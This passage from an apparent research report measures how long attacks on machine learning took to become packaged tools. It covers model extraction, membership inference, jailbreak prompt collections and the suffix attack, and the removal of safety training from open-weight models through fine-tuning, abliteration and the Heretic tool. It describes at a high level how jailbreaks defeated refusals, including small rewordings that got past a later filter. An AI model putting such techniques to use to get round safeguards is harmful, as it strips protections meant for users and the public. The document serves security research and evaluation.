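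The cost of queries explains even less. Copying the larger BigML tree in 2016 would have cost about $20 at most, and copying the final layers of ada and babbage cost $16 in total. Truong, Maini and colleagues (2021), who released their code, note in *Data-Free Model Extraction* that their attack is a bigger threat to models that run on a user's own device, because the attacker can usually query them without limit at no extra cost. There is little sign that attacks on such models led to many general tools, as they should have if cost were the main obstacle. Cost matters more for distilling a large language model, but the companies with a reason to do that can generally afford it.

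Providers' control over access better explains the case of the final-layer attack. A tool that depends on one feature of one service can suddenly stop being useful, so few people would want to maintain it. But this risk shouldn't deter people who want to test their own models, and they are the main audience for libraries like the Toolbox.

Weak demand is probably the most important reason there are few general tools for extraction. Defenders needed a constant supply of adversarial examples to train sturdier models and compare defences, while an extraction test mostly shows a company that someone with enough queries could copy its model. Attackers have little use for a general tool either, since they usually want one particular model and may already have the skills to train a substitute. The Toolbox's maintainers did keep working on its extraction attacks, and Trusted-AI's *ART 1.5.1* lists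 a new option for two of them and a worked demonstration. But Owotogbe and colleagues found that extraction was still only a small part of what robustness tools support.

IBM Research's announcement of version 1.4 fits this explanation. IBM Research wrote that business users were especially interested in attacks that reveal training data, because of strict privacy regulations. Most of the announcement covers those attacks, and only one clause mentions extraction. A company that exposes its customers' records may have to answer to a regulator, whereas a copied model mainly harms the company itself.

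## Membership inference: an attack packaged as a privacy audit

The privacy rules that interested IBM's business users seem to have influenced most membership inference tools. Nearly everyone who packaged the attack presented it as a way to audit a model, and most of them were privacy researchers or companies with their own models to check.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) described the first membership inference attack on these models. The preprint came out in October 2016, a month after the extraction attacks on Amazon and BigML, and the team presented the paper at a security conference in 2017. Statisticians could already tell from a dataset's summary statistics whether a particular person was in it, so October 2016 is the start date only for attacks on machine learning models.

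### How a model reveals its training data

Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on than on new ones, especially if they have overfitted, meaning they have learned the quirks of the training data. Shokri and his co-authors exploited this with "shadow models", imitations of the target that the attacker trains on known data. The attacker then trains another model to tell from a shadow model's output whether a record was in its training data.

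The attack had a median accuracy of 94 per cent against models that Google's service had trained on 10,000 retail purchase records, and 74 per cent against models that Amazon's had trained on the same records. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On hospital discharge records from Texas, the attack's accuracy was over 70 per cent.

High confidence on its own is weak evidence that a model was trained on a record, because some records are easy for any model. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) presented a likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, that accounts for this by testing each record separately. LiRA compares the target's confidence in a record with that of models trained with the record and models trained without it. It first converts each confidence $p$ to a score, $s = \ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$, because the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

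Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis for a patient's record with 98.2 per cent confidence, which is a score of 4. The attacker's comparison models score 4 on average if they trained on the record and 2 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The likelihood ratio is:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{in})}{p(s \mid \text{out})} = \frac{e^{-(4-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(4-2)^2/2}} = e^2 \approx 7.4$$

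The score is 7.4 times as likely if the record was in the training data than if it was not. For a textbook case, both groups of comparison models might have an average score of 4. The ratio would then be 1, and the same 98.2 per cent confidence would not indicate whether the record was in the training data.

Even with a ratio of 7.4, an attacker who guesses that a record was in the training data can be wrong most of the time. If half of the candidate records were in the training data, a record with that ratio has an 88 per cent chance of being one of them. If only one in 100 was, the chance is 7 per cent. Researchers have usually tested the attack on candidates of which half were in the training data, which makes it look more reliable than it would be in practice.

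Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) reran the attack on image and purchase data in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, with members making up at most 10 per cent of the candidates. They trained the target models with ordinary precautions against overfitting and didn't let the attacker use the target's own training data to set the score threshold for membership. The share of positive guesses that were correct often fell sharply from nearly 100 per cent. At the strictest settings, the records the attack flagged also changed a lot from one training run to the next.

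### Dating the packages

A National University of Singapore page for the Shokri paper links to the authors' code. The first packaged tool seems to be *mia*, a Python library from a privacy lab at EPFL, a Swiss university. Its PyPI page describes it as an implementation of the original shadow-model attack for people who want to evaluate their own models. According to Ecosyste.ms, *mia* was first released on 23 September 2018, 23 months after the preprint.

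Whether mia counts as maintained is debatable. Its second and last release came four days after the first. The developers archived the project in January 2023, citing a lack of capacity in the notice on spring-epfl's *mia* page.

Four better-known tools arrived in 2020. Shokri's lab, by then in Singapore, opened the ML Privacy Meter repository in April, and Murakonda and Shokri (2020) described the tool in *ML Privacy Meter* in July. Google announced membership tests for its TensorFlow Privacy library in a June post by Song and Marn (2020), *Introducing a New Privacy Testing Library in TensorFlow*. IBM's Toolbox had inference modules by the second half of the year, and PrivacyRaven followed in October. The lag from the first preprint was 42 to 45 months for ML Privacy Meter and 48 months for PrivacyRaven.

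Google's tests worked from the target model's own predictions, without shadow models, so their lag should be measured from a different date. The simplest attack of this kind, which treats a record as a member if the model's error on it is low, had been published by 2018.

| Attack | First description | First dated tool | Tool lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models | October 2016 | mia, September 2018 | 23 |
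| Shadow models, leaving out mia | October 2016 | ML Privacy Meter, April to July 2020 | 42–45 |
| Low error on the record | 2018 or earlier | TensorFlow Privacy, June 2020 | At least 18 |
| Likelihood ratio (LiRA) | December 2021 | PrivacyGuard, by October 2025 | No more than 46 |
| Zlib, for language models | December 2020 | pandora_llm, by June 2026 | No more than 66 |
| Min-K, for language models | 2023 | pandora_llm, by June 2026 | No more than 41 |

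The last three lags are upper limits, because an earlier package may have included the attack. PrivacyGuard comes from Meta, and pandora_llm from researchers at Harvard. Zlib compares the model's error on a text with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks that text, since repetitive text is easy for any model to predict. Min-K uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

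As with adversarial examples, the dates leave out some practical problems. ML Privacy Meter was first released on PyPI, the usual source of Python packages, in May 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *privacy-meter* page. Measured to that release, its lag is 67 months. *Attacks against Machine Learning Privacy (Part 2)* (2021), a privacy researcher's tutorial, describes constantly switching between software setups because TensorFlow Privacy worked only with the old version of TensorFlow until late 2020.

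The code for LiRA appeared in the TensorFlow Privacy repository when the paper was published, but in a folder for research. For a while, the repository therefore contained a strong attack as the researchers' own code and a much weaker one as a packaged test.

### What the audit purpose changed

The use of membership inference for privacy audits doesn't seem to have made packaging especially fast. The tool mia took 23 months to appear, close to the 21 months for the fast gradient sign method, and the better-known tools took almost two more years.

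Regulation may explain why so many of these tools came out in 2020. Murakonda and Shokri built theirs around the data protection impact assessment, which European law requires for risky projects that use personal data. They also pointed to recent guidance from the UK's privacy regulator and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that named membership inference as a threat to training data. The UK regulator's investigators were going to use its guidance to check companies' compliance.

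Google gave a more technical reason. It already offered differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, but the noise can make models noticeably less accurate. Song and Marn wanted developers to be able to measure leakage and see whether milder methods reduced it. Google had used the tests internally before releasing them.

Later packages have similar aims. Ecosyste.ms' *LeakPro* page describes LeakPro as a tool for assessing leaks before an organisation shares a model or a synthetic dataset. British public funders supported SACRO-ML, and Ecosyste.ms' *SACRO-ML* (2025) page lists membership inference under statistical disclosure control.

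The early tools relied on an auditor's knowledge of which records were in the training data. To evaluate the attack, a user of mia supplies some records that were in the training data and some that weren't. An outsider doesn't have those lists and has to choose a score threshold without them. The packages therefore reduced the skill needed for an audit more than the skill needed to find out whether a stranger's record was used to train someone else's model.

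Packaging the attacks as audits also encouraged simple summary scores. TensorFlow Privacy produced a "vulnerability score", and ML Privacy Meter reported an overall risk as well as a risk for each record. Averages can be badly misleading here. Carlini and his co-authors compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is dangerous.

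In a real example from the LiRA paper, the simple low-error attack was 60 per cent accurate on an image classifier, but among the 1 per cent of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. The paper recommended counting how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging almost no non-members. LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks by that measure, and most of the attacks available at the time failed. The paper also noted that existing libraries, including the ones from Google and Shokri's lab, were already the basis for most privacy checks on models in production.

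PrivacyGuard is better documented than typical author code. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) report in *PrivacyGuard* that automated tests cover more than 90 per cent of its core code, and they provide tutorials on standard datasets. But their demonstration of LiRA uses seven shadow models, compared with the 256 that Jebreel and Sánchez took from the original work. An auditor who copied the demonstration would probably underestimate the leakage.

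### Do the attacks work on language models?

The early tools mostly targeted classifiers. Large language models are harder to attack because developers train them on enormous amounts of text and often use each passage only once, so it leaves less of a trace.

The first results looked good anyway. Researchers usually report them as an AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Several studies reported about 0.8, often on test sets like WikiMIA (2023), which uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members.

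But old and new articles differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a simple word-counting program, with no access to the language model, identified 94.7 per cent of WikiMIA's members while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of non-members. It did far better than the best attack proposed for the test set, so the attacks may have been detecting when an article was written.

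*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) introduced a more careful test set, MIMIR, on which the attacks often did little better than guessing. But its creators removed texts that overlapped with the training data from the non-members only, which made the two groups different again. Word counting alone could tell them apart with an AUC of up to 0.86 on some parts of MIMIR.

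Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by stopping partway through a training run. They used the text the model had already seen as the member group and the remaining text as the non-member group. Because the developers had shuffled the training data beforehand, the groups differed only by chance. The researchers tried six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

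A larger test, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), found somewhat more leakage. The researchers matched members and non-members on wording, and where possible on date and quality, then ran 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Zlib, one of the simplest attacks, tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. But it scored only 0.59 on text from the main stage of training. Its average was higher mostly because curated maths problems from a later stage were much easier to detect. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, enough to make an attack that does no better than chance look excellent.

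All of these attacks skip training comparison models, which takes a lot of compute, so they might be too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models to run LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters. LiRA clearly beat guessing, so the models do leak information about what they were trained on. Under typical training conditions, though, its AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model. Going from 128 comparison models to 256 made almost no difference, but training a small model on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Repetition might also partly explain why maths problems are easy to detect, if copies of them appear several times in the training data.

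These results make tool lag a poor guide to the threat from membership inference. Packaged tools now cover language models: PrivacyGuard supports them, and pandora_llm has documentation, tests and all six attacks from the Harvard study. But Wang and colleagues released pandora_llm along with evidence that its attacks mostly don't work on ordinary pretraining text. The attack that does work requires training around a hundred comparison models, which almost nobody could afford to do for a leading commercial model. A lag figure for membership inference is therefore informative only if it is reported with the type of model the attack has been shown to work on. People could run a working attack on overfitted classifiers by 2018, or by 2020 if mia doesn't count, but large language models have packaged tools and no practical attack yet.

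Auditors have the opposite worry, that a test will miss a real leak. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC don't measure how much a language model has memorised, and calls for a shared benchmark with several measures. Until there is one, a company that runs a packaged test on its language model and gets an AUC near 0.5 can't tell whether the model is private or the attack is weak. Even if the AUC is right, it is an average, and the attack could still identify a few people's records every time.

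## Jailbreak corpora: prompts shared before the papers

People wrote the first chatbot jailbreaks in ordinary language, without code, tried them on ChatGPT and posted the ones that seemed to work. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and jailbreak prompts were circulating online by December. Academic collections followed in 2023, so ready-made prompts were available before the papers.

### What the forums had

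*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest early collection, 1,405 jailbreak prompts gathered from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. The paper first appeared in August 2023, and a later version extends the data to December 2023. The title comes from DAN, a family of prompts that got ChatGPT to answer as if it had no restrictions.

The artefact lag for the earliest prompts is minus eight months, measured from August 2023. It is minus seven for DAN, which the researchers first found in a post from 8 January 2023, and minus six for JailbreakChat, a website whose prompts date from February. Other researchers had already studied smaller sets of fewer than 100 prompts, and measuring from one of those papers could bring the figures closer to zero. The lag is zero if measured from the first public description of any kind.

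Jailbreak prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to a website and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because the people sharing it had asked others to keep it off public platforms. Some jailbreaks may therefore have been in private use for months before the earliest record anyone can find.

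Most people who posted prompts were probably amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. A few were much more persistent, including a Discord account that refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

### What the papers added

Forum users already had a rough idea of which prompts worked from discussing it in the comments. Shen and colleagues added controlled measurements. They had GPT-4 generate 390 questions on 13 topics restricted by OpenAI's usage policy and reviewed the questions by hand. They then asked six models each question five times with each of 55 prompts. They also sorted the whole collection into 131 groups of similarly worded prompts, most of them very small.

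With the average jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5, then ChatGPT's standard model, answered 68.5 per cent of questions. This overstates the effect of the jailbreaks, because the model answered 41 per cent of the questions without one, including nearly all those about political lobbying. Questions about illegal activity show the effect more clearly. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3 per cent of those without a jailbreak, 51.7 per cent with the average prompt and all of them with the best one.

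Obscure prompts could be as effective as famous ones. The researchers tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups, and 16 succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. A vendor that blocked only the best-known jailbreaks would have missed these.

The paper also made the prompts easier to get by putting all 1,405 in one public dataset. JailbreakChat had contributed only 79 of them. The exact count is doubtful. Shen and colleagues' labellers agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 400 prompts, but Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, considered the dataset's labels inaccurate and redid them by hand.

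### An attack that began as a paper

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks. Their attack finds a suffix, a string of text that gets a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. They found suffixes using open-weight models and then tried them on commercial ones. When they tried several suffixes on each request, the attack worked for 86.6 per cent of test requests on GPT-3.5 and nearly half on GPT-4, but rarely on Claude 2.

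The researchers released their code with the paper, along with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing refusals. They had already shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They expected the release to add little harm in the short term because handmade jailbreaks were already widespread. The forum corpora therefore made it easier to justify publishing the automated attack.

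A general tool for checking language models for weaknesses, the command-line program garak, already existed. Its version 0.9 came out on 12 June 2023, according to piwheels' *garak* page. A year later, in their paper *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) listed DAN prompts and the suffix attack among the program's tests. They wanted non-specialists to be able to test any model, and noted that much of the attack code from papers needed significant changes before it allowed this.

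Other packages appeared in early 2024. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Releases Red Teaming Tool for Generative AI* reported the launch of PyRIT, which Microsoft built for security professionals and engineers. PyRIT also supports the suffix attack, though its first release may not have. *EasyJailbreak* (2024) put 11 attacks into one installable package. Across ten models, the attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time on average.

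*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes two more projects from 2024. HarmBench is a framework for comparing automated attacks and models' ability to refuse. *JailbreakBench* (2024) provides a fixed set of harmful behaviours and a public collection of prompts that attacks have produced. The table therefore gives an artefact lag for JailbreakBench and tool lags for the other packages.

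| Attack | First description | Package | Date of inclusion | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN prompts | January 2023 | garak | By June 2024 | No more than 17 |
| Suffix attack | July 2023 | HarmBench | 2024 | 6–17 |
| Suffix attack | July 2023 | PyRIT | February 2024 or later | At least 7 |
| Suffix attack | July 2023 | EasyJailbreak | March 2024 | 8 |
| Suffix attack | July 2023 | JailbreakBench | April 2024 | 9 |
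| Suffix attack | July 2023 | garak | By June 2024 | No more than 11 |
| AutoDAN | October 2023 | garak | December 2023 | 2 |

The suffix attack took at most eight months to reach a packaged tool, and less if HarmBench, PyRIT or garak included it before EasyJailbreak did. The first membership inference attack took 23 months. The suffix attack was probably faster partly because garak, a general tool for language models, came out a month before the paper, so nobody had to build one first.

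AutoDAN, a method that automatically generates hard-to-spot jailbreaks, took two months to get into garak. A copy of garak's release notes on Safety CLI credits the addition to Erick Galinkin, a garak developer. Adversarial example attacks were often packaged fastest when their authors were involved, but AutoDAN shows that a tool with active developers can add an attack quickly without its authors' help. HarmBench fits the older pattern better, because Andy Zou and Zifan Wang worked on both it and the suffix attack.

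These lags are consistent with Fang and colleagues' remark that adding an attack to a shared framework by hand takes weeks or months. AI agents that turn papers into working code could make the process much faster.

### Why a prompt needs so little packaging

Running most of the attacks on image classifiers involves installing a library, connecting it to a model and choosing an attack, while using a jailbreak prompt only involves copying it into a chat window. Many of the forum prompts work with almost any request, and prompts written for ChatGPT often work on other models. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, the best prompt for each of the six models succeeded at least 91 per cent of the time.

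Forum users also helped maintain the prompts. JailbreakChat's users voted prompts up or down depending on whether they worked, and the site listed the most popular ones first. From September 2023, websites supplied most of the new prompts in the collection, and some users began offering a prompt and a model together as a service. Finished prompts and something close to a hosted service were available before most of the packaged tools, which reverses the usual order.

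Tools like garak are mainly useful for testing at scale. A garak test can send thousands of prompts to a model and record which ones get through, which helps a company check a product before release, but someone with a single harmful question needs only one prompt that works. The tool also has to judge the model's answers, which Derczynski and colleagues consider a severe and unsolved problem. Some of garak's tests look for telltale words and can easily miss a harmful answer in a different form.

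The suffix attack needs more packaging than a forum prompt because finding a new suffix requires running a search. But the suffixes are also text, and garak includes both ready-made ones and the means to generate more. Zou and colleagues told the vendors about the examples in their paper before publishing it, so they expected those examples to stop working, but someone with the code could still search for replacements.

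### How long prompts keep working

CleverHans and similar libraries decayed because the frameworks underneath them changed. Jailbreak prompts are plain text and don't depend on a framework, but they can stop working whenever a vendor updates its model or filters. The developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so a prompt that works on one of those copies will keep working for as long as someone uses it without adding a filter.

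The best evidence on commercial models comes from Shen and colleagues, who ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success, 11 largest groups | Best prompt, 11 largest groups | Average success, smaller groups | Best prompt, smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

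The June update made almost no difference, but the November update stopped most of the prompts. A typical DAN prompt from January 2023 therefore probably worked on OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3.5 for between five and ten months. The prompts would have kept working longer for anyone who still had access to an older version.

The November model refused some of the old prompts even when the question was a simple sum. OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the prompts, whatever the user was asking. Small changes to the text often got past it, and raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7 to as much as 85.7 per cent. An outdated corpus can therefore still give an attacker a useful starting point.

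Piet and colleagues studied how a jailbreak detector ages, using prompts from February to December 2023. They trained it on the first month of data and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 per cent to 5.5 per cent over nine months, so most of the later prompts still resembled the early ones. Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions reduced the share it missed from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, with one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts.

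Real attackers might be harder to catch. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector, and they left automated attacks out of the main dataset. They also had no access to vendors' traffic, so they used votes on JailbreakChat to estimate how often people used many of the prompts. Still, they make a good case that separate detectors could shorten a prompt's useful life, because retraining a detector is much quicker and cheaper than retraining a large model.

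Both studies use prompts from 2023, and vendors' defences have changed a lot since then. Testing old prompts also doesn't show how hard it would be to find new ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

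### The MLCommons benchmark

More recent evidence on known attacks comes from the Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in 2026 by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Its researchers tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, then repeated the test after altering the requests with known jailbreak techniques. They implemented 12 attacks but left one out of the results because the automated judges couldn't assess it properly.

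The main measure is the Resilience Gap, the fall in the share of safe answers when the requests include a jailbreak:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe share without attack} - \text{safe share under attack}$$

Unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three models with no more than 31 billion parameters. Maple and colleagues treat this as a preliminary result because there were so few models. The gap for one of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, may also be overstated because the team had used that model to choose attack settings and to generate prompts for one of the attacks.

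Jailbreaks made the most difference on topics where models otherwise gave the fewest unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent for violent crime and from 3.65 to 17.85 per cent for indiscriminate weapons. Role-play and template attacks were the most effective category, producing unsafe answers 35.7 per cent of the time on average. Role-play was already common in the forum prompts of 2023, so the approach seems to have lasted much longer than most of the individual prompts.

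Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks than without them. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, as GPT-3.5 apparently did in November 2023. Alternatively, they may have failed to understand the altered requests, or the judges may have misread the answers.

The judges are a serious weakness of the benchmark. On a set of 859 human-labelled answers, they passed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe. The second error rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judges flagged only 18.65 per cent of answers under attack, and at that error rate they would have flagged 37.9 per cent even if every answer had been safe. The labelled set probably contained harder cases. It's hard to say how many of the benchmark's answers were actually unsafe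 without knowing the judges' error rates on those answers.

Older attacks may also no longer work as well as their papers reported. Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce the published success rates in their benchmark. They suggest that newer models may be less vulnerable to attacks from several years ago, but note that papers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others require the answer to be useful to an attacker.

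MLCommons publishes each model's grades and overall gap, along with results by type of harm and category of attack, averaged across models. It also publishes the scoring rules and the judges' error rates. The earlier v0.5 kept the models anonymous, according to MLCommons, but the new version names them. The consortium withholds the altered prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from training models to pass the test. Approved auditors and researchers can see the full records. Others can see that role-play attacks still work, but can't find out which published attacks the benchmark used or how old they were.

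## Removing safety training from downloadable models

As with jailbreaks, ready-made products came before the research. Hobbyists were sharing "uncensored" chat models by about the spring of 2023, roughly half a year before the best-known paper on the risk. The first well-known tool that could remove a model's safety training with one command came more than two years later. For most of that time, downloading a model that rarely refused took far less skill than making one.

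### Models before tools

The early uncensored models came from fine-tuning, or further training. In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning compromises the safety of aligned models "even when users do not intend to". The artefact lag is about minus six months measured from that paper, because the models came first, and zero measured from the first public description of any kind. A tool lag makes little sense for this method, since ordinary training software was already enough.

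A cheaper method came out of research into how models work internally. In June 2024, the preprint *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al.) reported that a small part of a model's internal activity can determine whether it refuses a request. People usually call models altered using this finding "abliterated". The team had already described the finding in a forum post before the preprint, and *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (Labonne, 2024) credited that post on 13 June.

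Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released the one-command tool, Heretic, in November 2025. The tool lag was 17 months from the preprint and somewhat more from the forum post. Before Heretic, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), removing safety training required a working knowledge of a model's internals.

The practical barrier to removing safety training may have fallen earlier. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, August 2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, reported that people were often making these models with automated scripts, which they shared on hosting sites. A shared script usually falls short of a packaged tool, but one of these may have been good enough to count as one.

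| Method | First description | What is timed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, from the first models | Spring 2023 | Ready-made models, spring 2023 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, from Qi's paper | October 2023 | Ready-made models, spring 2023 | About −6 months |
| Abliteration | June 2024 or earlier | Ready-made models, 2024 | Probably weeks |
| Abliteration | June 2024 or earlier | Heretic, November 2025 | At least 17 months |

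The third row is the least certain, because the date of the first abliterated model is not firmly established. But a community was already making and sharing uncensored models, and people outside the research team were writing about the finding by mid-June.

How long a new model stays unmodified may now be a more useful figure for defenders. The Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a startup called Abliteration launched a version with many of the safeguards removed on 31 August. If Z.ai kept to its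 schedule, that was about three days after the release. The blogger jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, described a modified copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash about a week after that model came out.

The delay gave defenders two weeks in which outsiders couldn't alter the model. Any refusal training Z.ai added during that time lasted only days for people willing to use a modified copy.

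The startup Abliteration is one of several companies that charge for access to such models. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (heise online, 2026) describes its business as useful to security teams but also a new source of misuse. Another company, Venice.ai, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist. It sells access to its uncensored text models, starting at 20 cents per million input tokens, and to a model altered with Heretic.

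Some hosted services, including paid ones, were available before the one-command tool. By August 2025, Lin and colleagues had found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, including an erotic role-play service that reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

### Counting the modified models

Garcia and colleagues at the AI security company 10a Labs made the most detailed count of models with their safety training removed. They searched Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing open-weight models, using 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30.3 per cent as false hits.

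The remaining 12,360 repositories dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. They included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The rest were 547 merges of several models and 178 datasets.

GPT-5 labeled each candidate only once, and the researchers didn't check its labels by hand or measure its error rate. They also counted repositories rather than distinct sets of parameters, so a model uploaded by two people would count twice.

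At least 1,055 accounts had produced an original model and at least 1,011 had repackaged one, but only 24 per cent of producers did both. Most producers (61 per cent) published a single model. Repackaging was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the compressed copies. The largest of the three took requests from the public.

The study's main argument is that deleting an original does little, because copies survive in other accounts and on other sites. This is based on an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original. That average is a bit misleading, because one producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9, and many obscure models may well have no copies at all. The argument is strongest for the popular models, which presumably matter most.

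### How much of the rise was due to Heretic?

Garcia and colleagues found no models made with Heretic from October 2025 and 132 from November, 55.5 per cent of that month's originals. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool came out and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

The November figures are good evidence that Heretic increased the number of models being made instead of just replacing older methods. If 132 models were 55.5 per cent of the total, the total was about 238, so people made about 106 models without the tool, or at least without saying they had used it. That is more than the earlier monthly average.

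But the same arithmetic suggests that Heretic doesn't explain the whole rise. In the first quarter of 2026 it accounted for 54 per cent of new originals. Applying that share to the whole period after its release gives:

$$0.54 \times 338 \approx 183 \text{ with Heretic}, \qquad 338 - 183 = 155 \text{ without}$$

Output without Heretic therefore rose from 89 models a month to about 155. Heretic models made up roughly three quarters of the total increase of 249 a month. Heretic's true effect could be larger, because 21 per cent of originals in the full dataset don't show how their makers altered them, and some of those may be Heretic models. It could also be smaller, because some Heretic users would have succeeded with another method if Heretic hadn't been available.

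There are a few other reasons to be careful with the before-and-after comparison:

- An average over 22 months hides any growth during those months. If production was already climbing by late 2025, 89 a month is too low a baseline.
- The researchers dated each repository by when it went online, but could find only those that still existed when they searched. Models deleted before then are missing, and older models have had more time to disappear.
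- Heretic models may be easier to find, if their makers tend to put the tool's name in the title.
- There were more good models to alter. Models built on Chinese ones went from 1 per cent of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because Alibaba's Qwen models had become so widely used.

None of these seems big enough to explain a jump from zero to more than half of all output in one month. Heretic probably caused most of the increase, though probably not all of it.

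The cumulative number of producers also rose, from roughly 640 to 1,055. About 29 new producers appeared each month before Heretic, compared with about 92 a month afterwards. Heretic users were also less likely to stop after publishing one model: 48.7 per cent did so, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of people who used fine-tuning. One account altered models from 72 different families in 79 days.

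The method hardly changed in November 2025, but many more people could use it, and they used it more often. This is close to what Hagendorff meant by deskilling.

### What people built with them

Garcia and colleagues also found evidence that people were using uncensored models as well as producing them. Their search of GitHub found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to one. Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared, so Heretic can't have started the acceleration.

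The researchers think the cause was easier distribution, particularly through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43 per cent of the applications, while only 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent of the applications use Dolphin, a family of uncensored models that Ollama offers by default. There are many other uncensored families, so people seem to have chosen whatever was easiest to install.

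That explanation also relies on timing. AI coding assistants were getting much better in the same months, and people may have been writing more small applications of every kind. Separating the two explanations would require comparing these applications with similar ones built on ordinary models. Still, either explanation fits the dates better than Heretic does. The 17-month wait for a tool probably made little difference to people who only wanted to use an uncensored model, because they already had such models.

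The study classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, but this figure again comes from an AI classifier that nobody checked. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware, and also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include much that is unpleasant but not criminal. The classifier labelled the other 75 per cent "ambiguous" and none as plainly harmless, although 16 per cent of the applications were document-processing tools.

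Hacking tools appear to be only part of the malicious quarter. The dataset contains 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators. Even if all of those were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 malicious programs would be something else, such as chatbots or role-play programs.

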